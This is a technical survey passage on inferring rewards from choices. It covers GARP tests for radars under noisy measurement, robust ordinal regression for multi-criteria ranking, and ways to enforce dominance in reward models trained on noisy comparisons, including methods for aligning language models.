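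*Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2019) infers a reward from choices on many menus without assuming that the reward is a weighted sum. The chooser is a radar that tracks several drones, and the observer controls the drones. In each round n, the radar divides its time among the drones, and β_n(i) is the share it spends on drone i. The observer's manoeuvres determine how precisely the radar can predict each drone's position, and this precision α_n(i) acts as a price. After rescaling, the radar can choose any division with α_n · β_n ≤ 1. The observer wants to know whether the radar maximizes some reward that increases with the time spent on each drone.

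This is the shopper's problem again, so Afriat's inequalities provide both the test and a reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated a related case, in which the radar adapted its waveform, and gave the radar 50 pairs of prices. Its responses passed the test whether it maximized the product of two quantities or their sum, while random responses failed with high probability.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, requires the reward to be strictly increasing, which excludes the constant reward. He recommends keeping the whole set of rewards that fit, because any increasing transformation of a reward explains the same choices. To predict the response to new prices, the observer finds every response that would keep the record consistent with GARP. An analyst who needs a single reward can take a point near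 the centre of the set of solutions to Afriat's inequalities, but this choice is again a tie-breaking rule.

### Testing responses measured with noise

The drones can only estimate how much time the radar spends on them. Suppose the observer records β̄_n = β_n + ε_n, where ε_n is random error with a known distribution. The recorded responses can then fail GARP even though the true ones pass. Krishnamurthy and colleagues take as their null hypothesis that the true responses maximize some increasing reward. Their test statistic Φ* is the smallest non-negative Φ for which there are numbers u_t and positive λ_t with

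$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\,[\,\alpha_t \cdot (\bar\beta_s - \bar\beta_t) + \Phi\,]$$

for every pair of rounds. With Φ = 0 these are Afriat's inequalities, and a larger Φ makes them easier to satisfy. For any fixed Φ the existence of a solution is a linear problem, so a computer can search for the smallest value.

The test compares Φ* with the largest disturbance that the noise could have caused in any of these comparisons:

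$$M = \max_{s \ne t}\ \alpha_t \cdot (\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_s).$$

If the null hypothesis holds, the true responses satisfy Afriat's inequalities. Replacing them with the recorded responses lowers each bracket by at most M, so Φ* is at most M. The observer can't see M but can find its distribution by simulating the noise. The test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if at most 5% of the simulated values of M reach Φ*. A true maximizer fails the test at most 5% of the time, because Φ* is at most the actual M, which falls in the top 5% of its distribution only 5% of the time.

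The fruit shopper bought (4, 1) at prices (2, 1) and (1, 4) at prices (1, 2). Each time, the other basket would have cost $3 less, so Φ* is 3. If each recorded quantity has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.4, M reaches 3 only about 1.8% of the time, so the test rejects. With a standard deviation of 1, M reaches 3 about 34% of the time, so recording errors could easily explain the conflict.

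The theorem in both works also includes the converse, that the null hypothesis is true whenever Φ* is at most M, but this can't be right in general. Suppose the shopper actually bought (4, 1) and (1, 4), but the record lists (7, 0) and (0, 5). Then Φ* is still 3 and M is 6, yet the true purchases fail GARP. The 5% bound still holds because it doesn't depend on the converse, but passing the test does not prove that the agent maximizes anything.

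When measurements are noisy, passing the test can be very weak evidence that a radar is a maximizer. Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated a radar that tracked 3 targets over 20 rounds and compared it with one that responded at random. When the measurement error had a standard deviation of 0.1, the test could not distinguish the two. Using a stochastic search to find better prices reduced the chance of mistaking the random radar for a maximizer, at the 5% level, from about 1 to about 0.2. The choice of menus matters here for the same reason as in shopping experiments. However, they measured the improvement only against the kind of random radar they simulated. They also have a version of the test for a radar that observes the prices with noise, but they do not analyze the case where both kinds of noise are present.

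All this assumes the agent is not trying to mislead the observer. Krishnamurthy describes how a radar could hide its reward by choosing slightly worse responses, so that its true reward barely satisfies Afriat's inequalities. The designer decides how close the reward should come to violating them, then minimizes the loss in performance. Krishnamurthy reports that small losses in performance can hide the reward substantially.

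He also extends the test to groups of radars that may be coordinating. Their choices are Pareto-efficient if no feasible change would make one radar better off without making another worse off. When the observer sees each radar's response, the test requires a separate solution to Afriat's inequalities for each radar. When the observer sees only the group's total and part of each response, the test must also search over ways to divide the rest among the radars, which requires integer programming. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) uses a linear program when every response is visible, reconstructs a reward for each agent, and uses a statistical detector to extend the test to noisy observations.

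## Ranking options on several criteria: what every admissible ordering agrees on

Syed and Schapire's program had to drive well under every admissible set of weights. Decision analysts face a similar problem when they advise someone renting an office or hiring a manager. In a method called robust ordinal regression, they score the options on several criteria, ask the person to compare a few of them, and work out which other comparisons follow, whatever the person's exact values are.

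Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, proposed a version named UTA-GMS. It assumes that the person's reward, which this field calls a value function, is a sum with one term for each criterion:

$$U(x) = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + \dots + u_n(x_n).$$

Each u_i can be any function that never falls as the criterion improves. In the driving experiments, each term was a weight times a feature, so every extra unit of speed was worth the same. Here, later units can be worth less than earlier ones, or nothing. UTA, a method from 1982, built each u_i from straight line segments and picked one value function from those that fit the person's statements. Greco and colleagues consider that choice arbitrary and keep every function that fits.

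### Two linear programs

To compare options x and y, the analyst lists the levels of each criterion that occur in x, in y or in the options the person has already compared, and adds the worst and best levels on the scale. Call these levels g_i^0, g_i^1, …, g_i^m, from worst to best. The unknowns are the values of u_i at these levels, and they must satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
U(c) &\ge U(d) + \varepsilon && \text{if the person prefers } c \text{ to } d,\\
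U(c) &= U(d) && \text{if the person is indifferent},\\
u_i(g_i^{j}) &\ge u_i(g_i^{j-1}) && \text{for every criterion and level},\\
u_i(g_i^{0}) &= 0, \quad \textstyle\sum_i u_i(g_i^{m}) = 1,
\end{aligned}
$$

where ε is a very small positive number. If the person says only that c is at least as good as d, the first line becomes U(c) ≥ U(d). The analyst then solves two linear programs under these constraints:

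$$d(x,y) = \min\,[U(x) - U(y)], \qquad D(x,y) = \max\,[U(x) - U(y)].$$

If d(x, y) is at least 0, x is at least as good as y under every admissible function, and x is necessarily preferred to y. If D(x, y) is at least 0, x is at least as good as y under at least one admissible function, and x is possibly preferred to y. Since d(x, y) equals −D(y, x), it is enough to solve one program for each ordered pair, which makes 90 programs for ten options.

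The last constraint, like the requirement that the driving weights sum to 1, rules out the constant reward but still lets an option tie with one it strictly dominates. Before the person states any preferences, the necessary relation is the dominance relation, and if dominance doesn't rank two options, each is possibly preferred to the other. Each statement that dominance doesn't already imply adds to the necessary relation and removes something from the possible one. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) applies the same two definitions to value functions close to the best-fitting one.

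### Renting an office

Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps*, give an example with four criteria. The person has compared offices 1 to 5 and now has to choose between x and y:

| Office | Commute (minutes) | Gym | Size (m²) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | no | 400 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 50 | yes | 200 | 5,000 |
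| 3 | 50 | no | 200 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 50 | yes | 400 | 12,000 |
| 5 | 15 | no | 200 | 12,000 |
| x | 45 | no | 450 | 5,000 |
| y | 15 | yes | 180 | 12,500 |

The person says that office 1 is at least as good as office 2, office 3 at least as good as office 4, and office 4 at least as good as office 5. Write t for the value of cutting the commute from 50 minutes to 15, g for the value of a gym, s for the value of having 400 m² instead of 200, and r for the value of paying 5,000 instead of 12,000. The statements then become

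$$t + s \ge g + r, \qquad r \ge g + s, \qquad g + s \ge t.$$

Some of the levels of offices x and y don't appear in the statements, so the analyst has to assume the worst for x. The analyst doesn't know how much of t comes from the first five minutes saved, so x's 45-minute commute counts as 50 minutes. Office x's 450 m² is worth at least as much as 400 m², and y's 180 m² is worth at most as much as 200 m². If y's commute had been 10 minutes, x could not be necessarily preferred, because those last five minutes could be worth any amount.

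So x is necessarily preferred to y if s + r is always at least t + g. The second and third statements give r ≥ t. The first gives s − g ≥ r − t, so s ≥ g as well. Adding these inequalities gives s + r ≥ t + g. The smallest possible difference between the two sums is 0, which occurs when t and r are 1/3 and g and s are 1/6.

Belahcene and colleagues prove that every necessary preference has a proof of this kind. One option is necessarily preferred to another exactly when, after this rounding, the comparison is a sum of the person's statements and dominance facts, each multiplied by a non-negative number. Here the multipliers are 1, 2 and 2. The closure of choices and dominance, which settled comparisons for general menus, only links comparisons end to end. With an additive function, the analyst can also add comparisons together and cancel whatever appears on both sides.

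A list of multipliers may not convince the person, so Belahcene and colleagues explain the result as a series of swaps, each between two criteria. The series starts from x, rounded to 50 minutes and 400 m². Trading the extra space for a gym makes the office no better, since s ≥ g. Trading the low cost for a short commute also makes it no better, since r ≥ t, and the resulting office dominates y. Some necessary preferences have no such explanation. When one exists, the shortest can be arbitrarily long with three or more criteria, but its length is bounded if each criterion has only two levels in the person's statements.

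### What additivity adds

Suppose someone prefers an option with scores (1, 3, 0) to one with scores (3, 1, 0). Under an additive function,

$$u_1(1) + u_2(3) + u_3(0) > u_1(3) + u_2(1) + u_3(0).$$

Replacing u₃(0) with u₃(7) on both sides keeps the inequality true, so the person must also prefer (1, 3, 7) to (3, 1, 7). Monotonicity alone does not imply this, because neither option dominates the other and no chain connects them to the first choice.

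The office example shows how much difference this makes. With two levels for each of four criteria there are 16 possible offices and 120 pairs. Dominance ranks 65 of the pairs and leaves 55. Chains of the three statements and dominance facts settle 26 of those 55, while additivity settles 47. Three trade-offs account for the other 8 pairs:

- a shorter commute against more space;
- more space against a shorter commute and a gym;
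- a lower cost against a shorter commute and a gym.

This example is unusually favourable because the statements and the questions use the same two levels of each criterion. When the options have many different levels, the analyst must round more often, losing information each time. Spliet and Tervonen (2014) concluded in *Preference inference with general additive value models and holistic pair-wise statements* that general additive functions are "unlikely to be useful by themselves" for decision support when people only compare pairs of options.

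One response is to attach probabilities to the possible preferences, as Kadzinski and Tervonen do in *Robust multi-criteria ranking with additive value models and holistic pair-wise preference statements*. If every admissible combination of t, g, s and r that sums to 1 is equally likely, there is a 75% probability that more space is worth more than a shorter commute. This is more informative than knowing that both answers are possible, but the 75% depends on assuming that all combinations are equally likely, and the person never said that they were.

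### When criteria interact

The inference from (1, 3, 0) to (1, 3, 7) is wrong if the third score changes how much the others matter. Suppose the options are job candidates and the scores are for sales experience, international experience and skill with people. An employer might think that sales experience is worth more in someone who is good with people, and use the reward

$$V(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.2x_3 + 0.3\min(x_1, x_3).$$

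This gives (1, 3, 0) a value of 1.1 and (3, 1, 0) a value of 0.9, but gives (1, 3, 7) a value of 2.8 and (3, 1, 7) a value of 3.2. The reward increases in every score, so the employer respects dominance. An analyst who assumed additivity would still recommend the wrong candidate, and could not detect the mistake from the employer's one statement.

This reward is a Choquet integral, a kind of average that gives a weight μ(S) to every set S of criteria instead of to each criterion separately. The empty set has weight 0, the full set has weight 1, and adding a criterion to a set never lowers its weight. To evaluate an option, sort its scores from lowest to highest as x₍₁₎, …, x₍ₙ₎, and let S_k be the set of criteria on which it scores at least x₍ₖ₎. Then, with x₍₀₎ = 0,

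$$C_\mu(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(x_{(k)} - x_{(k-1)}\big)\, \mu(S_k).$$

In the hiring example, sales experience and skill with people each have a weight of 0.2, but together they have a weight of 0.7. For (3, 1, 7), all three scores reach 1, two reach 3, and one reaches 7, so the value is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.2, or 3.2 as before.

For any given option, the formula is linear in the weights, so Angilella, Greco and Matarazzo (2010), in *Non-additive robust ordinal regression*, can find the necessary and possible preferences using linear programs with the weights as unknowns. The person can also state which criteria matter more and which pairs of criteria reinforce or duplicate each other.

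The extra freedom weakens the inferences. With ten criteria there are 1,022 unknown weights, or 54 if only pairs of criteria can interact. In the office example, if each criterion scores 1 at its better level and 0 at its worse one, an office's value is the weight of the set of criteria on which it scores 1. Any ranking that respects dominance is then possible. The three statements therefore determine only the same 26 pairs as the chains did, and the order of x and y is again undetermined.

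Choquet integrals also compare scores on different criteria directly, so they need a common scale, as *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) notes. For example, someone has to decide how short a commute must be to count as much as 400 m². *Using a new parsimonious AHP methodology combined with the Choquet integral* (2017) builds this scale in a separate step before inferring the weights. *Robust ordinal regression for value functions handling interacting criteria* instead starts from an additive function, then adds a bonus for pairs of criteria that reinforce each other and subtracts a penalty for pairs that overlap.

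### When no function fits

Suppose the person looking for an office insists that y is strictly better than x. Then no additive function fits all four statements. Greco and colleagues suggest that the person may have made a mistake, that their preferences may be unstable or depend on a criterion that isn't on the list, or that their preferences may not be additive.

To find out which statements to reconsider, the analyst gives each one a variable v that is either 0 or 1, and solves

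$$\min \sum v_{c,d} \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(c) - U(d) + M v_{c,d} \ge \varepsilon$$

for each statement that c is better than d, along with the other constraints from before. For "at least as good", ε becomes 0, and an indifference needs one constraint in each direction with the same v. M is a constant slightly larger than 1. Since all values lie between 0 and 1, setting v to 1 makes the constraint true for any function, which amounts to withdrawing the statement. The program therefore finds a smallest set of statements to withdraw, much as the Houtman–Maks measure finds the fewest purchases to drop. The analyst then adds a constraint that excludes this set and solves again to find others.

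In the office example, withdrawing any one of the four statements is enough, so the analyst shows the person all four and asks which one to revise. A person who doesn't want to revise any of them can accept a limited total error instead, but some necessary preferences may then not match what they said.

No chain of statements and dominance facts leads from x to y, so some ordering that respects dominance fits all four statements, and they conflict only with additivity. Perhaps the person would have time to use the gym only with a short commute. If t, g, s and r are 5, 2, 4 and 6, and having both a gym and a short commute adds a bonus of 4, then y is worth 11 and x is worth 10. The other three statements still hold because none of offices 1 to 5 has both. *Robust stochastic sorting with interacting criteria hierarchically structured* (2020) automates this kind of repair for a Choquet model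 that sorts options into classes. It finds all the smallest sets of interacting pairs that fit what the person said. But an interaction can also hide a mistake in what the person said, so it is worth asking them whether the bonus makes sense before adding it.

### Choosing the next question

A question about a pair that the necessary relation already ranks can reveal a conflict, but only questions about open pairs can narrow down the admissible functions. Some open pairs are better to ask about than others. In the original office example, with three statements, the analyst could ask whether a shorter commute is worth more than extra space. If it is, extra space can't be worth more than a shorter commute and a gym together. If it isn't, the lower cost must be worth at least as much as a shorter commute and a gym, because r ≥ g + s ≥ g + t. Either answer settles two of the three open trade-offs.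 Asking about one of the other two could settle all three, but the less helpful answer would settle only the trade-off asked about.

The order of the questions affects how many the person has to answer, but there are too many possible orders to search them all. *Heuristics for prioritizing pair-wise elicitation questions with additive multi-attribute value models* (Ciomek, Kadziński and Tervonen, 2017) therefore proposes rules of thumb for choosing questions when the aim is a full ranking. In *Heuristics for selecting pair-wise elicitation questions in multiple criteria choice problems* (2017), the same researchers look only for the best option and ask at each step about the pair that most reduces the remaining uncertainty. *Efficient pairwise preference elicitation allowing for indifference* (2017) lets people declare a tie when two options are too close to judge, meaning that their values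 differ by less than a personal threshold.

It can also help to show the person which comparisons are still open. *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (2021) looks for the smallest set of value functions that displays both the necessary preferences and the disagreements. Three are enough for an example with ten countries. For the offices, two functions show both sides of every open trade-off. One sets t, g, s and r to 5, 2, 4 and 6, and the other sets them to 2, 1, 6 and 7.

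People are also surer of some answers than of others. In a hiring example from Greco and colleagues, a chief executive has interviewed four candidates and has a tentative opinion of a fifth he hasn't met. The analyst computes one necessary ranking from his confident statements alone and a second, more complete ranking that adds the tentative statements, so the executive can see which conclusions depend on them.

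These precautions don't catch a wrong answer that is consistent with the others. If the person looking for an office says by mistake that a shorter commute is worth more than extra space, some additive function still fits all their answers, so the integer program has nothing to repair. But their true value function is no longer admissible, and further correct answers can't make it admissible again unless they produce a conflict. Probabilistic fitting avoids this because it makes the true function less likely instead of excluding it.

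## Reward models trained on noisy comparisons: ways to impose the dominance order

Suppose x dominates y, but when ten people each compare the two, six of them prefer y. With no other data, the Bradley–Terry model sets the reward gap g = r(x) − r(y) so that the predicted chance of x winning equals x's share of the wins:

$$g = \ln\frac{4}{6} \approx -0.41.$$

The fitted reward ranks the dominated option first, but this could easily be sampling noise. Even if each judge had a 60% chance of preferring x, x would win four or fewer of the ten comparisons about 17% of the time.

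If we require g ≥ 0, the best fit is g = 0, because the likelihood peaks at −0.41 and falls to the right of it. This constraint raises the total loss only slightly, from 6.73 to 6.93. But a tie still violates strict dominance, and requiring g > 0 leaves no best fit, because a smaller positive gap always fits better. The analyst therefore has to pick a positive margin m and require g ≥ m. With m = 0.1, the predicted chance that x wins is 52.5%. The analyst has to choose m on other grounds, since fit to these ten comparisons only improves as m shrinks.

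A constraint between two options also changes how their comparisons with other options affect their rewards. Suppose x beats a third option z in 7 comparisons out of 10, and y beats z in 8 out of 10. With r(z) fixed at 0, the unconstrained fit gives x a reward of 0.89 and y a reward of 1.33. Under the constraint r(x) ≥ r(y), both get ln(15/5), or 1.10, as if they were a single option that had won 15 of its 20 comparisons with z.

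With many options, each dominance fact adds one linear inequality and the loss stays convex, so standard software can find the best fit. If a ▷ b ▷ c, only the neighbouring pairs need constraints. Statisticians call estimation under such order restrictions isotonic, and *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) connects it with paired comparisons.

### Adding artificial wins

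A simpler method, which needs no special software, is to add k artificial comparisons that x wins. The gap becomes ln((4 + k)/6), so two added wins produce a tie and five produce a gap of ln(9/6), or +0.41. Five wins are not always enough. If y had won 60 of 100 real comparisons, five added wins would leave the gap at −0.29, and reversing the order would take more than 20.

The added wins also distort the estimates for pairs already in the right order. If x had won six of the ten real comparisons, five added wins would raise its predicted chance of winning from 60% to 73%. If nobody had compared x or y with anything, the artificial wins would be the only data on them, and the fitted gap between their rewards would grow without limit. A penalty on large rewards, or a prior distribution over rewards, prevents this.

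*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) tested this method on a program that questions a user to find the option they like best. The program had two ways of using the assumption that more of every objective is desirable. It could add artificial comparisons, start from a linear reward and correct it with the user's answers, or do both. Measured by the utility of the best option found after each question, both methods did better than using no prior information, and the best results came from starting with the linear reward and using artificial comparisons throughout. The paper's explanation is that a linear starting point is only a rule of thumb and can hinder the search later on, while the artificial comparisons assume only monotonicity.

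### Penalties, monotone networks and slopes

A penalty term leaves the data alone and charges the model for violations. For a list D of dominance pairs, training minimizes

$$\text{loss} + \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \max\big(0,\ m - [r(x) - r(y)]\big).$$

In the example with a margin of 0.1, a penalty weight λ of 0.5 moves the gap from −0.41 to −0.20. A weight of 1 produces a tie, and a weight of 1.25 or more produces the full margin. With 100 comparisons in the same proportions, the full margin would require a weight of at least 12.5, so a weight large enough at the start of data collection may be too small later. Squaring each violation makes the penalty smoother, but with m = 0 it never quite removes the violation, because the penalty for a tiny violation is almost zero.

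When numbers describe the options, a neural network can respect dominance by construction. One such network is

$$r(x) = \sum_j v_j\, \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ji} x_i + b_j\Big),$$

where all the v's and w's are positive and φ is strictly increasing. Raising any x_i raises every term it enters, so dominance holds strictly for every pair of options, including ones that nobody has compared. The gap can still be tiny. If the ten comparisons were the only data, training would shrink the weights, and the gap would approach 0 without reaching it.

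The choice of φ can rule out sensible rewards. If φ is convex, as many popular choices are, the whole reward is convex, and an extra unit of something can never be worth less than the previous one. A more flexible design takes the minimum of several maxima of linear formulas:

$$r(x) = \min_k \max_j\, (w_{kj} \cdot x + b_{kj}), \qquad w_{kj} > 0.$$

With enough formulas, this can approximate any continuous increasing reward on a bounded set. Afriat's reward for budget purchases is the special case in which each maximum contains only one formula.

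A Gaussian process takes a different approach. It is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite list of points are jointly normal. If the functions are smooth, their slopes are jointly normal with the values, so an analyst can feed in information about slopes as if it were data. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) does this with a method that Riihimäki and Vehtari published in 2010. At selected points, it adds an artificial observation that the reward increases in criterion i, with likelihood

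$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\nu}\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_i}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant ν controls how strict the requirement is, and the paper sets it to 10⁻⁶. A slope of −0.00001 then has a likelihood of Φ(−10), which is practically zero, so the posterior distribution contains almost no functions that fall at the selected points. Between those points the function could still dip, although smoothness makes this less likely. The paper also cautions that such a flexible model may need more answers from the person than a simpler one.

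### Repairing the order after fitting

The last method accepts whatever rewards r̂ the model produced and replaces them with the closest ones that respect dominance:

$$\min_r \sum_i (r_i - \hat r_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad r_x \ge r_y \text{ whenever } x \trianglerighteq y.$$

For a chain of options, the computation averages neighbouring rewards that are out of order and repeats until none are. If the fitted rewards, from the most dominated option to the least, are 1, 4, 3 and 2, it first replaces both 4 and 3 with 3.5. The last reward, 2, is still lower than 3.5, so it averages 4, 3 and 2, giving 1, 3, 3 and 3.

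In the example with z, this changes the fitted rewards of 0.89 and 1.33 to 1.11 each, almost the same as the 1.10 from the constrained fit. If the true rewards respect dominance, the repaired rewards are always at least as close to them, in total squared error, as the original ones. This holds because the rewards that respect dominance form a convex set, and moving to the nearest point of a convex set never takes you further from any point inside it. The repair covers only the options on the list, so a new option could still get a reward that is out of order.

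| Method | Gap after the ten comparisons | Where dominance holds |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −0.41 | only where the data happen to agree |
| Constraint with margin 0.1 | 0.10 | on every listed pair |
| Five added wins | 0.41 | on listed pairs, unless enough real comparisons disagree |
| Penalty, margin 0.1, weight at least 1.25 | 0.10 | on listed pairs, if the weight is large enough |
| Monotone network | just above 0 | everywhere |
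| Gaussian process with slopes | depends on the prior | near the selected points, with high probability |
| Repair after fitting | 0 | on the options repaired, with ties |

### When the options are texts

These methods require a list of dominance pairs or options described by numbers. Chatbot replies come with neither, and they receive far fewer comparisons than the pair in the example. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast reward modelling with chatbot arenas, where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better. In one arena, 130 models averaged more than 26,000 matches each. In reward modelling, annotators typically compare a given reply only once, so N replies yield about N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate rewards from random comparisons would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

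Developers therefore train one network to compute the reward from an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the prompt and reply. We don't know whether a higher value of any individual number in an embedding is better, so making the network monotone in those numbers would be pointless. The dominance order has to be defined on some other description of the text.

Analysts can score each reply on several attributes, such as accuracy and clarity, and compare the scores like baskets of goods. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward that is a weighted sum of rubric scores to rankings of replies. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings. As in the driving case, strict dominance requires positive weights. The fitting formula doesn't ensure them, but an analyst could add them as a constraint. For Gemma and Qwen, the rubric-based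 reward agreed with several neural reward models about as well as those models agreed with one another on a test of harmfulness and helpfulness. Agreement was weaker for GPT-OSS, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45. A reward built from readable scores can therefore come fairly close to a neural one, though their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

Rubrics with yes-or-no criteria also provide dominance, if meeting a criterion never counts against a reply. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the criteria as questions on an exam and the reply's quality θ as the ability that the exam measures. In the standard two-parameter version of such a model, the chance of meeting criterion j is

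$$P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}},$$

where b_j is the criterion's difficulty and a_j, its discrimination, measures how sharply it separates good replies from bad ones. The estimated quality rises with the sum of the discriminations of the criteria that the reply meets. If these are 2, 1 and 0.5, a reply that meets only the first criterion ranks above one that meets the other two, although counting criteria would rank them the other way. Dominance doesn't settle that pair. It does rank a reply that meets the first and third criteria above one that meets only the first, and both methods agree with it as long as every discrimination is positive.

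A third possibility is to create the pairs. If an editor takes a correct reply and changes one date to a wrong one, the original strictly dominates the edited version. Such pairs can serve as artificial wins or penalty pairs without a human judge. But the edit must not change anything else that matters. Deleting a sentence, for example, removes information but may also make the reply easier to read. A network could also learn to recognize the edits without learning to reward accuracy, so a test should include naturally occurring errors.

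It isn't obvious how far apart the rewards of two nearly identical texts should be. For a single comparison, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training always pushes the two rewards further apart. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models*, dealt with this by setting a cap Δ* on the gap Δ between the preferred and the rejected reply:

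$$-\log \sigma(\Delta) - \log \sigma(\Delta^* - \Delta),$$

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is smallest at Δ = Δ*/2. The cap is lower for replies that are more alike, either in length or in their embeddings. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only slightly. When the researchers used the reward to train a dialogue model, its win rate as judged by GPT-4 was 2.48% higher than with the usual method. Random or fixed caps did slightly worse than no cap, which suggests that the similarity information matters. This prior knowledge concerns the size of a gap and not its direction, so it doesn't replace a dominance relation. If annotators mistakenly prefer the reply with the wrong date, the capped reward learns their mistake too, only with a smaller gap.

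### Dominance pairs in training a language model

Per-attribute scores can also train a language model directly. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, worked with models that answer requests by calling software tools. For each request, the model writes four replies, and each gets a score for correctness from −3 to 3 and a score for the length of its reasoning, which rises to 1 at 512 words. Suppose the scores are:

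| Reply | Correctness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.9 |

The averages are 1.5 and 0.7. An existing method, GD²PO, discards every reply that is above average on one score and below average on another, because the two scores would push the model in opposite directions. Here it discards replies 1, 2 and 3. But reply 4 dominates the other three, and reply 2 dominates reply 1, so there are still four clear comparisons. Unlike these comparisons, GD²PO's decisions depend on which other replies the model wrote. When Xu and colleagues enlarged groups from 4 replies to 64, the decision changed for 16% of the original replies.

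GPDPO keeps GD²PO's filter and adds a loss for every dominance pair that includes a discarded reply:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[u(y_w) - u(y_l)]\big).$$

Here y_w dominates y_l, β is a constant, and u(y) is the change in the log-probability the model assigns to reply y since generating it, averaged over the reply's tokens (the pieces of text, roughly words, that a language model produces one at a time). The loss therefore makes the dominating reply more likely relative to the dominated one. It adjusts only the discarded replies and holds the retained ones fixed for comparison.

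Xu and colleagues counted 52,421 available dominance pairs in a GD²PO training run of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, but one reply was better on both scores in only 6,374 of them. The GPDPO run had similar counts, 52,631 and 6,338. So nearly 88% of the pairs qualify only because dominance allows a tie on one score. In the GD²PO run, 29,229 pairs, more than half of the total, had equal correctness and different lengths, so the model learns from them only to reason at greater length. Another 16,818 had equal lengths and different correctness.

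The researchers then tested the trained models on 597 questions from API-Bank, a collection of tool-use tasks:

| Training method | Correct |
|---|---|
| GD²PO, no added pairs | 62.48% |
| Pairs ordered by total score | 61.81% |
| Pairs better on both scores | 63.48% |
| All dominance pairs (GPDPO) | 64.99% |

Ordering replies by their total score did worse than adding no pairs, so the benefit doesn't seem to come simply from having more comparisons. That makes sense, because a total score settles the conflicts between correctness and length that GD²PO was designed to avoid. But the differences are small. GPDPO answered 15 more questions correctly than GD²PO and 9 more than the variant that required improvement on both scores, and each figure comes from a single evaluation of one trained model. GPDPO had the highest accuracy across two model sizes and two sets of scores, beating the best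 alternative by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points each time. This is encouraging, but it would take repeated training runs to establish how much the tied pairs contribute.

### Letting judges say "incomparable"

GPDPO uses the scores to determine which pairs dominance leaves unranked. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, propose asking the judge instead. A judge comparing two drives can prefer either one, call them equally good, or call them incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other safer. Existing methods usually discard pairs that a judge can't decide, but Drago and colleagues treat an answer of "incomparable" as information about a conflict between objectives.

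Their model gives each drive a list of d rewards, one per objective. If δ is the list of differences between two drives, each answer has a score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| prefer the first | (δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2 |
| prefer the second | −(δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2 |
| equally good | α |
| incomparable | γ√d · std(δ) + β |

The probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score. The standard deviation, std(δ), is large when one drive is better on some objectives and worse on others. With two objectives and α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the judge prefers the first drive about 84% of the time if it is better by 3 on both. If it is better by 3 on one and worse by 3 on the other, the judge says "incomparable" 64% of the time. In this second case, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that sums the rewards would predict an even split, as it would for two identical drives.

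Drago and colleagues prove that their model's most likely answer is correct in the extreme cases, where one drive is far better or far worse on every objective by the same amount, but it can be wrong for other dominance pairs. For example, a drive that is better by 6 on speed and equal on safety dominates, yet with γ = 1 the model gives "incomparable" a probability of 75%. With two objectives and β at most 0, keeping γ below 1/√2, or about 0.71, ensures that "incomparable" is never more likely than a preference for the dominating drive.

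The extra answer makes fitting harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, if a model handles the extreme cases correctly, its loss cannot be convex in the reward differences for all four answers. The correct answer is "incomparable" for both "faster but less safe" and "safer but slower", but "equally good" for the midpoint between them, where there is no difference. Training can therefore stop at a suboptimal solution, and their bound on the error includes a term that more data doesn't remove.

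### Whether a win raises the winner's score

"Monotonicity" can also refer to a different property. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) study how scores change when someone adds the comparison "y beats z" to the training data. One would expect y's score to rise and z's to fall. This property concerns how a model responds to data and involves no dominance relation, so a model can have it and still rank a dominated option first. The Bradley–Terry model with a separate reward for each option responds to new comparisons as expected, but it still produced the gap of −0.41.

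For models that share parameters between options, Bareilles and colleagues prove that the gap between y and z grows. Their theorem covers losses such as Bradley–Terry's and applies when training has reached a strict minimum and the new comparison has a very small weight ε. The gap then changes by approximately

$$\varepsilon\, c\; v^{\top} H^{-1} v,$$

where c is positive, v lists how the gap responds to each parameter, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At a minimum where H is positive definite, this is positive as long as v isn't zero. If the scores are linear in the parameters and the loss has a suitable convex regularization term, the gap never shrinks, however many such comparisons one adds.

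The score of y itself can fall when the model learns that y is better than z. For example, a model with one parameter θ might give y the score θ and z the score 3θ. The gap, y's score minus z's, is −2θ, so learning that y is better lowers θ. If θ falls by 0.1, y's score falls by 0.1 and z's falls by 0.3, so the gap increases by 0.2.

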